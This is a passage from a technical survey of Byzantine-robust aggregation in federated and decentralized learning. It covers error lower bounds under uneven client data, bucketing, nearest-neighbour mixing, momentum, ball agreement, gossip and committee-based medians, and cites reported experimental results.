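On two-class data, every rule in these experiments lost accuracy or failed outright, even with a server. A better rule could recover only part of that loss, because an honest client with unusual data can look exactly like a Byzantine client.

### One set of gradients, two explanations

Suppose a server trains a one-parameter model with ten clients, two of which may be Byzantine. It receives eight gradients equal to 0 and two equal to 1. If the clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If two of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest clients sent six 0s and two 1s, and their mean is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same output. An output of 0.125 is wrong by 0.125 either way, and any other output has a larger error in one of the two cases.

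Larger batches reduce noise, but they do not help here because two honest clients whose data really differ will keep sending 1 however many examples they use. Watching the clients over many iterations does not help either, because a Byzantine client can act like an honest client with unusual data throughout training.

Robust rules do not return the compromise of 0.125, because the eight clients that agree may be all the honest clients, and strong validity then requires an output of 0. The geometric median is 0, so its error is zero in that case but 0.25 if two of the eight are Byzantine and the two clients with unusual data are honest. If all ten clients are honest, the true mean is 0.2 but the median is still 0, so the two clients with unusual data have no influence on the update.

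Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much accuracy robust rules lose on MNIST with 20 clients and no attacker. They made each successive digit rarer and gave the clients different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.75 per cent accuracy, the geometric median 82.60 and the coordinate-wise median 80.36. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the two medians' scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were alike, the geometric median reached 98.62 per cent.

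### A floor under the error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe each rule by a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. It is the smallest number for which the output $\hat g$ always satisfies

$$\lVert \hat g - \bar g_H \rVert^2 \leq \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \text{ honest}} \lVert v_i - \bar g_H \rVert^2$$

whichever $n-f$ clients are honest. This is a squared version of the earlier bound on the geometric median. The ten gradients show how small $\kappa$ can be. If the clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest gradients have no spread, so the output must be 0. In the other case, an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, while the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average is 0.1875. The coefficient is therefore at least one third. For general $n$ and $f$, the same argument gives $\kappa \geq f/(n-2f)$.

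The next table lists the proven coefficients for ten clients. The figures for centred clipping come from Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. Centred clipping limits each vector's difference from a central point to a maximum length and then averages.

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
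| Centred clipping | 0.29 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.67 | 7.88 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 5.06 | 7.11 | 12.25 |
| Krum | 6.75 | 8.00 | 10.50 |

The medians have large coefficients because a single Byzantine vector can decide the result when honest clients are evenly split. Suppose five honest clients send −1, five send 1, and one Byzantine client also sends 1. The honest mean is 0, but six of the eleven vectors are at 1, so the geometric median is 1, while the plain mean of all eleven is about 0.09. Allouah and colleagues use examples like this to prove that the coefficients of both medians and of Krum stay above a fixed value, however small the share of Byzantine clients.

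An error in each update limits how well the model can become. Let $Q_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences between clients by two numbers, $G$ and $B$, such that for all parameters

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \text{ honest}} \lVert \nabla Q_i(\theta) - \nabla Q_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \leq G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla Q_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

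$G$ measures the disagreement that remains when the honest gradients cancel out, and $B$ measures how fast the disagreement grows with the average gradient. They prove that no training algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient $\lVert \nabla Q_H \rVert^2$ below

$$\frac{G^2}{4} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2+B^2) f}$$

With $B=0$ and two Byzantine clients in ten, this is $G^2/12$. The ten gradients match it exactly, since $0.1875/12 = 0.125^2$.

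For gradient descent with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$, they prove that the average squared gradient norm over the iterations approaches a value of at most $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. With $B=0$ and two Byzantine clients in ten, the geometric median guarantees a gradient norm of at most about $2.67G$, while no algorithm can guarantee less than $0.29G$. The true worst case for the median could be anywhere in between. The guarantee also requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, so with the geometric median and one Byzantine client in ten, $B^2$ must be below 0.2.

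### How many Byzantine clients uneven data allow

The lower limit grows without bound as $f/n$ approaches $1/(2+B^2)$. Uneven data can therefore make training impossible long before half the clients are Byzantine.

The reason is that some honest clients' data may reveal little about a parameter. Suppose two clients' data favour the value 1, two favour 0, and the losses of the other six do not depend on the parameter. The server knows that two of the ten may be Byzantine. Either pair could be the dishonest one, and the other six give no information about which, so the server cannot choose between 0 and 1. In this example $B^2$ is 3 and the formula gives a limit of one fifth, or two clients in ten. If the six clients instead favour 0 as strongly as the others favour their values, this becomes the earlier example, where the uncertainty is only between 0 and 0.25.

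In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients flipped signs. Allouah and colleagues tested the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum, all with the mixing step described below. Every rule failed once Byzantine clients made up more than a quarter of the group, which is the theoretical limit for $B^2 = 2$, so ten honest clients could tolerate three attackers but not four. Because the theorem concerns the hardest possible losses, a better method might have tolerated a fourth attacker on this task.

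Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, also derive a lower limit on the error, proportional to $G^2 f/(n-f)$. If the published models must also hide each client's entire dataset, the limit has another term that grows with the number of parameters.

The floor disappears if $G=0$, which happens when a model is large enough to fit every client's data at once. All honest gradients then vanish at the same parameters, so a nonzero Byzantine gradient stands out there. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to such a point if $B^2$ is small compared with the inverse of the Byzantine share.

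### Averaging in random groups

Since the geometric median's error is proportional to the spread of the honest vectors, one remedy is to reduce the spread before taking the median. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with a method called bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the received vectors at random.
2. It divides them into groups of $s$.
3. It averages the vectors in each group.
4. It applies the robust rule to these averages.

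In the earlier example of eleven clients, five vectors are at −1 and six are at 1. If the server buckets them into random pairs, with one vector left over, many pairs contain one vector of each kind and average to 0. The median of the six group values is then exactly 0 in about 85 per cent of shuffles, compared with always 1 without bucketing.

Averaging vectors in groups of $s$ divides their expected squared spread by about $s$, but one Byzantine vector corrupts its group's average, so the share of corrupted inputs can grow by a factor of $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues choose the largest $s$ for which the rule still tolerates this larger share. The expected squared error of the geometric median then shrinks proportionally as the share of Byzantine clients falls.

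Averaging in pairs works best in large groups with few attackers. With one Byzantine client in ten, it reduces the geometric median's bound from 2.25 times the honest spread to roughly 1.9 times. With two, it raises the bound from 2.67 times to about 4.2 times, because two of the five averages may be corrupt. It also doesn't help the honest minority in the ten-gradient example, because at most two of the five averages contain a 1, so the median stays at 0. Groups of five would give 0.2, but a single Byzantine client would then control one of only two inputs.

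In the experiment without attackers, forming pairs raised the accuracy of the geometric median from 82.60 to 97.34 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the geometric median against a "mimic" attack, in which five of 25 clients copied one honest client. On uneven data, forming pairs raised its accuracy from 78.93 to 91.17 per cent. Plain averaging reached 92.73 per cent, because a copied gradient is never extreme and only gives one client's data more weight.

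### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method of *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each received vector with the average of the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies the robust rule to the $n$ averages.

With the eleven clients and $f=1$, each average covers ten vectors. A vector at 1 is averaged with the five others at 1 and four of those at −1, which gives 0.2. A vector at −1 becomes 0, because its ten nearest vectors are evenly split. Six of the mixed vectors are at 0.2 and five at 0, so the geometric median is 0.2 instead of 1.

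Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

For the geometric median with one Byzantine client in 100, mixing reduces the coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41. The formula does not guarantee an improvement for small groups. With ten clients, the coefficient rises from 5.06 to 5.39 if one is Byzantine, and from 7.11 to 16.2 if two are. These are upper bounds, so mixing may still help in practice.

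Mixing cannot make the median reflect the minority among the ten gradients. With $f=2$, the vectors at 0 stay there and those at 1 move to 0.25, so the median remains at 0. No fix could change this without giving up strong validity.

Allouah and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on MNIST data split very unevenly among 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. They repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for the geometric median alone and with each repair. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98 per cent.

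| Attack | Median alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Label flip | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Mimic | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| A little is enough | 92 | 40 | 81 |
| Inner product manipulation | 66 | 45 | 75 |

Sign flipping did more damage to the geometric median alone than any other attack in the table, so it is not always a mild test. Bucketing and mixing both helped against it. The difference between 91 and 86 per cent is small, since results varied by about four points between seeds. Bucketing did far worse than the median alone under "a little is enough", and mixing had the best worst-case result of the three methods.

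The other rules also needed mixing to withstand sign flips. Without it, Krum reached 51 per cent, the coordinate-wise median 28 per cent and the trimmed mean 27 per cent. With it, all three exceeded 82 per cent. The trimmed mean has a better coefficient than the geometric median, so its poor result shows that the coefficients are a weak guide to how a rule performs against a particular attack.

The accuracies in this experiment are the highest that each run reached at any point in its 800 steps, which overstates how well unstable runs performed. The comparison also leaves out plain averaging under attack, so it does not show how much the robust rules gained over no defence.

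### Momentum

Bucketing and mixing act on the vectors of a single iteration. Momentum averages over time instead. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends this average to the server:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta\, m_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i$$

With the common momentum coefficient $\beta = 0.9$, the noise in a client's message shrinks to less than a quarter of its original length if the true gradient changes slowly. The factor in the geometric median's bound stays the same but multiplies a smaller spread. Attacks that hide in the noise, such as "a little is enough", also have less noise to hide in.

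Momentum doesn't reduce the differences caused by clients holding different data, because a client with unusual data also has an unusual average gradient. In the analysis by Bolatov and colleagues, who combine momentum with robust aggregation, every other error term fades with time, but a term proportional to the spread of the honest clients' true gradients remains unless their data are alike.

All runs in the table above used momentum with $\beta=0.9$, including those with the median alone, which still reached only 58 per cent under sign flips. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly found momentum alone insufficient against "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation on uneven data, with five Byzantine clients among 25. Adding bucketing improved accuracy.

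Bolatov and colleagues add a step in which the server rescales the aggregated vector to a fixed length before updating the model. They tested this in 2026 on MNIST images sorted by digit, with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. The tests covered the geometric median, Krum and coordinate-wise rules under sign flips, label flips, "a little is enough" and an attack they call "mimic". They report that rescaling made training more robust than ordinary momentum across these attacks and rules. Their "mimic" attackers behave honestly for 50 iterations and then send the honest average multiplied by −2, so the results are not comparable with those of Karimireddy and colleagues.

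When clients' gradients are identical, a plain sign flip only shortens their average, and rescaling alone restores the lost length. A method that combines rescaling with a robust rule may therefore owe its advantage over ordinary momentum as much to the rescaling as to the rule. When clients hold different data, the flip also changes the average's direction, which rescaling cannot correct.

### When the plain average is the better choice

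Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that robust rules are too cautious for some realistic attacks. In label poisoning, a client's data have wrong labels, but the client otherwise follows the protocol. Their example is a spam filter whose users mark spam as legitimate mail.

Wrong labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's true gradient and the honest mean, and let $\xi$ be the largest such distance for an honest client. If $f$ of $n$ clients are poisoned, the plain average is off by at most $\delta A$, where $\delta = f/n$. A robust rule guarantees an error of at most $\rho\,\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule but cannot be below $f/(n-2f)$. With one poisoned client in ten, the average's bound is $0.1A$ and a robust rule's is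 at least $0.125\,\xi$, so the average has a better guarantee than any robust rule when $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$.

Whether this holds depends on how much the clients' data differ. With similar data, honest gradients lie close together, so $\xi$ is small and a poisoned gradient stands out. If each client has images of only one digit, honest gradients differ from each other about as much as poisoned ones do. Peng and colleagues measured $A$ and $\xi$ during training and found them close in this case.

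Their accuracy tests used ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the average with the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two rules that filter out suspicious gradients, but not with the geometric median. When each client held one class, the average was the most accurate rule, and the trimmed mean failed for neural networks. No rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the poisoned client was the only one with images of its class. When clients held similar data, the average was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for a simple linear classifier and about as accurate for neural networks.

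A plain sign flip fits the same argument late in training. The flipped gradient $-g_b$ is at most $\lVert g_b - \bar g_H \rVert + 2\lVert \bar g_H \rVert$ away from the honest mean. If the Byzantine client's data are no more unusual than an honest client's, this is at most $\xi + 2\lVert \bar g_H \rVert$. To first order, the plain average then keeps lowering the honest loss until

$$\lVert \bar g_H \rVert \leq \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\xi$$

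which is $\xi/8$ for one client in ten. The factor $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ equals $f/(n-2f)$, the smallest value of $\rho$ that any robust rule can have. On very uneven data, no robust rule can promise a smaller error against arbitrary vectors than the plain average achieves against a plain flip. The geometric median may still do better in a particular run.

All of this depends on $A$ being limited. A client that can send any vector can make $A$ arbitrarily large, which leaves the average with no guarantee, but the geometric median's bound still holds. Averaging therefore suits a system that verifies its clients' software but not their data. The geometric median is more suitable when clients may send anything.

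The server has no safe choice if it does not know which situation it is in. In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, Yi, You and colleagues describe two opposite types of attack and argue that no single rule is guaranteed to improve on the plain average under both. They propose that the server prepare two candidate models, each with a filter against one type, and let the clients vote after measuring each model's loss on samples of their own data. The losses add information that the gradients lack, but a vote still favours the majority. In the ten-gradient example, the eight clients at 0 would presumably outvote the two at 1, whether or not those two are honest.

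## Other ways to keep peers together

Most of the remedies for uneven data assume a server that applies the rule once. Peers must also keep their models together. The hyperbox algorithm is one way to do this, but peers can also agree inside a ball, agree exactly on the set of gradients, or exchange models with a few others at a time.

### Agreement inside a ball

The trusted box depends on the choice of coordinate axes, while a ball does not. Let $C$ be the centre and $R$ the radius of the smallest ball that contains all honest inputs. An output $y$ satisfies $c$-ball validity if

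$$\lVert y - C \rVert \leq c R$$

Cambus and colleagues introduced this condition for servers. The honest mean always lies in the ball, so a valid output is at most $(c+1)R$ from that mean.

Cambus and colleagues prove that achieving $c=1$ is sometimes impossible. Their construction has at least $d-1$ Byzantine clients, so the proof does not cover a model with a million parameters and only a few attackers. They also prove that a server can always achieve a $c$ below $\sqrt 2$ if most clients are honest. In a group of ten with up to three Byzantine clients, the geometric median already stays within 1.11 radii, so a server gains little from a new rule. Peers have more to gain, because repeated geometric medians may never converge.

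Milentijević and Schmid designed an algorithm for peers. In each sub-round, every client goes through these steps:

1. It exchanges vectors with all the others, using a broadcast that prevents anyone from getting two different vectors accepted.
2. For every subset of at least $n-t$ received vectors, it computes the smallest enclosing ball and enlarges the radius by a factor $\lambda$.
3. It finds the region that all the enlarged balls have in common.
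4. It moves to the centre of the smallest ball around this region.

Without the enlargement, the balls might have no common point. Each subset omits at most $t$ clients, so any $\beta = \lfloor (n-1)/t \rfloor$ subsets have a client in common, and their balls all contain that client's vector. Milentijević and Schmid prove that if every $\beta$ balls in a collection share a point, enlarging all radii by $\lambda = \sqrt{\beta/(\beta-1)}$ gives the whole collection a common point. This holds for any number of parameters, so the algorithm works for any $t < n/3$.

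The argument for convergence is short. Let $p$ be a point that lies in every honest client's region, and let $r$ be the radius of the ball in step 4, whose centre $y$ is the client's new vector. The region lies inside the enlarged honest ball, which implies $\lVert y-C\rVert^2 + r^2 \leq \lambda^2R^2$. Since $p$ is in the region, $\lVert y-p\rVert \leq r$. Together these give

$$\lVert y-C\rVert^2 + \lVert y-p\rVert^2 \leq \lambda^2 R^2$$

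so $y$ is at most $\lambda R/\sqrt2$ away from the midpoint between $C$ and $p$. This midpoint is the same for all clients, so each sub-round multiplies the radius of the honest ball by at most $\lambda/\sqrt2$. That is 0.75 for ten clients with $t=1$, and never more than 0.87. Melnyk applies step 4 to the safe area instead. This gives a factor of 0.71 and preserves convex validity, but the number of clients required still grows with the number of parameters.

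The ball's centre can move between sub-rounds, but Milentijević and Schmid show that the radius shrinks enough to keep every honest vector within $\sqrt{2\beta/(\beta-2)}$ original radii of the original centre.

For box validity, Cambus and colleagues prove only that the output is within $\sqrt d$ radii, or 1,000 for a million parameters. The bound is much smaller for a small group. The honest vectors lie in a flat space of at most $n-1$ dimensions, so the projection argument used for the median box gives $\sqrt{\min\{n-1,d\}}$ radii, which is 3 for ten clients. The table lists the number of sub-rounds that guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the radius of the honest ball, both for the ball algorithm and for agreement on each coordinate separately, which halves every coordinate's range.

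| Ten clients | Ball: radii from centre | Ball: sub-rounds | Box: radii from centre | Box: sub-rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1.60 | 25 | 3 | 12 |
| t = 2 | 2.00 | 35 | 3 | 12 |
| t = 3 | 2.45 | 49 | 3 | 12 |

In a small group, the ball therefore gives a moderately better position but needs two to four times as many sub-rounds. Its advantage is clearer in large groups. With 1,000 clients and $t=100$, the ball's limit is still 1.60 radii, while the box's limit rises to 32.

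MD-MEAN converges much faster than either. Milentijević and Schmid calculate that it stays within 7 radii when $t < n/4$. For ten clients and $t=1$, they calculate 3.6 radii, and five sub-rounds achieve the thousandfold reduction.

In the four-client example, the balls overlap without enlargement. A client that receives the flipped vector $(-2,-2)$ moves to $(1,1)$, as it does under BOX-GEOM. If the attacker copies $(3,3)$, the client moves to $(2,2)$, which is closer to the honest mean than BOX-GEOM's $(2.5,2.5)$.

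Ball validity only weakly limits the error in individual parameters. If honest gradients have noise of size $\sigma$ in each of a million coordinates, the honest ball has a radius of about $940\sigma$. For ten clients and $t=1$, the guarantee allows an error of $1{,}500\sigma$ in a single parameter, whereas box validity keeps each parameter within the honest range. An attacker cannot cause such an error just by sending one huge value. Every ball containing the attacker's vector would then be so large that its enlarged version covers the enlarged honest ball, and the client would return the honest centre.

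The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. A client needs 56 balls per sub-round for $n=10$ and $t=2$, and about 23 million for $n=30$ and $t=9$. In asynchronous networks the algorithm requires $t < n/4$, and with $n=10$ and $t=2$ each sub-round may shrink the radius by only three per cent, so shrinking it a thousandfold can take more than 200 sub-rounds. Both studies of ball validity contain proofs but no training experiments, so they do not show whether a smaller $c$ makes a model more accurate.

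### Exact agreement on the set of gradients

Peers can avoid repeated averaging by agreeing exactly on one list of gradients. They then all compute the same result, and the geometric median keeps every guarantee it has with a central server. If the peers also start from the same parameters, their models stay identical and need no separate agreement step. However, their software must perform the arithmetic in the same order, because rounding errors could otherwise make the models differ.

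In a group of ten, traffic is the main obstacle, more than the number of rounds, because the original Byzantine generals algorithm forwards every vector many times. Clients can avoid most of this traffic by forwarding hashes instead of vectors. A hash is a fingerprint of about 32 bytes, and in practice nobody can find two vectors with the same hash. Each client sends its gradient to all the others once. The clients then run the generals algorithm on short lists of the hashes they have received, and accept a gradient if at least $n-t$ of the agreed lists contain its hash.

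Every honest client's gradient passes this test. A Byzantine client's gradient can pass only if enough honest clients hold it. If it passes, at most $t$ honest clients lack it, and each of these requests it from $t+1$ clients that listed it, at least one of which is honest.

The next table gives the amount of data sent for ten clients and a million parameters of four bytes each, so one gradient is 4 megabytes. It assumes ten approximate sub-rounds, which is about $\log_2\tau$ at iteration $\tau = 1{,}000$. The protected versions use a two-step broadcast that Melnyk describes, in which clients forward everything they receive before accepting it.

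| Procedure | Rounds, t = 1 | Data, t = 1 | Rounds, t = 3 | Data, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, forwarding gradients | 2 | 3.2 GB | 4 | 144 GB |
| Exact, forwarding hashes | 5 | 0.37 GB | 7 | 0.52 GB |
| Approximate, unprotected | 10 | 3.6 GB | 10 | 3.6 GB |
| Approximate, forwarding vectors | 20 | 40 GB | 20 | 40 GB |
| Approximate, forwarding hashes | 20 | 3.6 GB | 20 | 3.6 GB |

Exact agreement with hashes sends about a tenth as much data as approximate agreement and takes fewer rounds. It sends the gradients only once, whereas approximate agreement produces new vectors in every sub-round and has to send those too. Exact agreement therefore looks like the better choice on a synchronous network with the group size that Cambus and colleagues tested. In large groups with many Byzantine clients, however, the generals algorithm sends far too many messages, even when they contain only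 hashes.

### Gossip between neighbours

All these procedures require every client to communicate with every other client. In gossip training, a client averages its model only with those of a fixed set of neighbours after each gradient step. Over many iterations, information spreads through the network and the averaging makes the models more similar.

One Byzantine neighbour can ruin a plain average, so robust versions limit how far any neighbour can move it. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes several. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi have each client shorten the difference between a neighbour's model and its own if that difference exceeds a threshold, but the threshold in their proof depends on knowing who is Byzantine. If a client may have up to b Byzantine neighbours, a later method by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx shortens the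 2b largest differences.

The links among honest clients keep their models close. If every path between two honest groups passes through Byzantine clients, the groups have no reliable way to learn from each other. According to El Mrini and colleagues, existing methods need a network that is at least $2f$-connected, which means that it stays connected after the loss of any $2f-1$ clients. Each client then needs at least $2f$ neighbours, or 20 if ten clients in a group of 100 are Byzantine, so the network can be sparse only if there are few attackers.

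*FedSharp*, by Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), needs many links between clients. It arranges them in a ring, and each client receives models from the $2f$ clients before it, so at least half of those models are honest. With 100 clients, 33 of them Byzantine, each client receives models from 66 others. The client discards models with a suspicious deviation in one parameter, averages the half with the lowest loss on its own data, and trains from that average.

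In this test, the clients also received each model with random transmission noise. FedSharp reached 93.5 to 94.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, against 29.4 to 38.1 per cent for an earlier ring method that picks a single model. Most of the gap under random-vector attacks comes from the noise, since the earlier method's accuracy declined in much the same way without any Byzantine clients. Sinha and colleagues did not test sign flips.

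Robust gossip leaves some error no matter how long training runs, because limiting the neighbours' influence also distorts honest models. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) remove this error by identifying the Byzantine clients. After a period of robust gossip, each client compares its neighbours' gradients on two separate batches, cuts its links to neighbours whose gradients look abnormal, and continues with ordinary averaging. If the honest clients remain connected, training converges at the same rate as without attackers.

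This proof assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution. On non-i.i.d. data, the test could cut off an honest client with unusual data. The clients also run the test only once, so an attacker that behaves well until then would keep its links.

### Pulling models from random peers

In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), a method by El Mrini and colleagues, clients choose new peers at random in every iteration instead of using a fixed network. Each client takes a step with momentum, requests the current models of $s$ peers, and combines them with its own using a robust rule. With 100 clients and $s=15$, an iteration moves 1,500 models, compared with 9,900 if every client received every other client's model. Because clients request models, attackers cannot force theirs on every client at once.

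Each client draws its peers at random, so the number of Byzantine peers it meets varies. If ten clients in 100 are Byzantine, a client that draws $s=15$ peers gets 1.5 Byzantine ones on average. But 90 honest clients make 18,000 draws in 200 iterations, and some of these include many more. El Mrini and colleagues set the limit at seven Byzantine peers per draw, or 44 per cent of the 16 models that the client combines. The chance that any honest client exceeds this limit during the 200 iterations is about three per cent. The researchers calculate that with more than ten Byzantine clients, attackers could form a majority in some draw.

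Choosing peers at random works better as the group grows. In simulations with 100,000 clients, a tenth of them Byzantine, 30 peers per client were enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 iterations. The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of clients.

RPEL has no separate agreement step. El Mrini and colleagues instead prove that each exchange multiplies the expected squared spread of the honest models by at most

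$$6\kappa + 6\,\frac{h-k}{(h-1)\,k}$$

where $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient of the rule, $h$ the number of honest clients in the group, and $k$ the smallest number of honest models that a client combines. The models draw closer if this is below one. Since no rule has a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, with $n$ and $f$ now counted within the sample, the first term alone exceeds one unless Byzantine clients supply less than an eighth of the models.

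The experiments went far beyond this limit but still succeeded. El Mrini and colleagues used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, and let the attackers send a different model to each client. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, and $s=6$, accuracy was close to 75 per cent against sign flips, "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation. Requesting all 19 other models did not improve accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was very high with 100 clients and $s=15$. RPEL was more robust than robust gossip on random fixed networks that carried the same traffic, especially with few links, and its worst-performing client did better.

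These results are stronger evidence about peer-to-peer training than the sign-flip tests of MD-GEOM and BOX-GEOM, where every client received the same vectors. But the results do not cover the geometric median.

### Committees that compute a median

*GISKARD*, by Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), gives all clients the same result without revealing any client's vector to anyone else. It computes an approximate coordinate-wise median by repeated counting. A root committee announces a trial value for a coordinate, and each client answers 1 if its own value is no larger and 0 otherwise. If more than half answer 1, the median is no larger than the trial value, and the search continues below it. Ten rounds narrow the range of possible values by a factor of about 1,000.

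Each client splits its answer into secret shares for a small committee, whose members can add up the answers without seeing them. The committees form a tree and pass their totals up to the root. They check that every answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine client can change a count by at most one. The root committee adds random noise for privacy, then publishes the next trial value.

All honest clients receive the same median, so their models stay identical if they start that way. Clients have no neighbours in the usual sense, so the safety condition applies to committees and requires that fewer than a quarter of each committee's members are Byzantine. Random selection makes this very likely if the Byzantine share of the whole group is sufficiently below a quarter.

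Touat and colleagues report that with a million clients, one per cent of them Byzantine, the busiest participant sends and receives up to 722 times less data than with a single committee. But with 1,000 clients, a tenth of them Byzantine, the busiest participant still handles 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single parameter, which takes 52 minutes at one gigabit per second. The amount of data is proportional to the number of parameters, so one update of a model with a million parameters would take about a century at that speed.

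The accuracy tests simulated the median without the cryptography. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy stayed near 91 per cent under sign flips with 11,850 clients, 24 per cent of them Byzantine. Uneven data reduced accuracy, as it usually does with a coordinate-wise median. In a test without privacy noise, where 25 of 100 clients used inner product manipulation, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96 per cent on moderately uneven data to 18 per cent on very uneven data.

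### Is a separate agreement step necessary?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use two agreement steps in every iteration, while RPEL manages with one exchange of models. The crucial difference is what the clients exchange. An exchange of gradients leaves existing gaps between the models in place, while an exchange of models can shrink them. Suppose each iteration separates two models by up to $a$ and the exchange then multiplies their distance by $q < 1$. The distance after the exchange settles at or below

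$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,a$$

which is just $a$ if $q$ is one half. It also shrinks as the learning rate falls.

Some robust rules do not reduce the distance between clients' models at all, which is the argument for a separate step. The attack that traps MD-GEOM could also keep the models apart if clients combined them with a geometric median. The experiments in which MD-GEOM trained successfully did not include this attack.

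Nearest-neighbour mixing helps keep peers together. In the ten-client example of the attack, a client that holds $v_1$ receives five copies of $v_1$ and four of $v_2$. If it replaces each vector with the average of the eight closest, the copies of $v_1$ move three eighths of the way towards $v_2$, and the copies of $v_2$ move to the midpoint. The geometric median is then three eighths of the way from $v_1$ to $v_2$. Clients that hold $v_2$ end up at five eighths, so one exchange reduces the gap to a quarter of its original size. Mixing therefore removes the known obstacle, though this does not prove that it works against every attack.

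Peers could also synchronise their models only occasionally. In the four-client example, an attacker could separate two models by 0.028 per iteration. If the peers agreed exactly on a common set of parameters every 30 iterations, the gap would stay below 0.85. Without such agreement, it could reach 28 after 1,000 iterations. The Covenant run, whose clients each took 30 local steps before combining their changes, suggests that training can work with such intervals. However, that run used a validator to screen the changes, while peers would have to rely on their aggregation rule.
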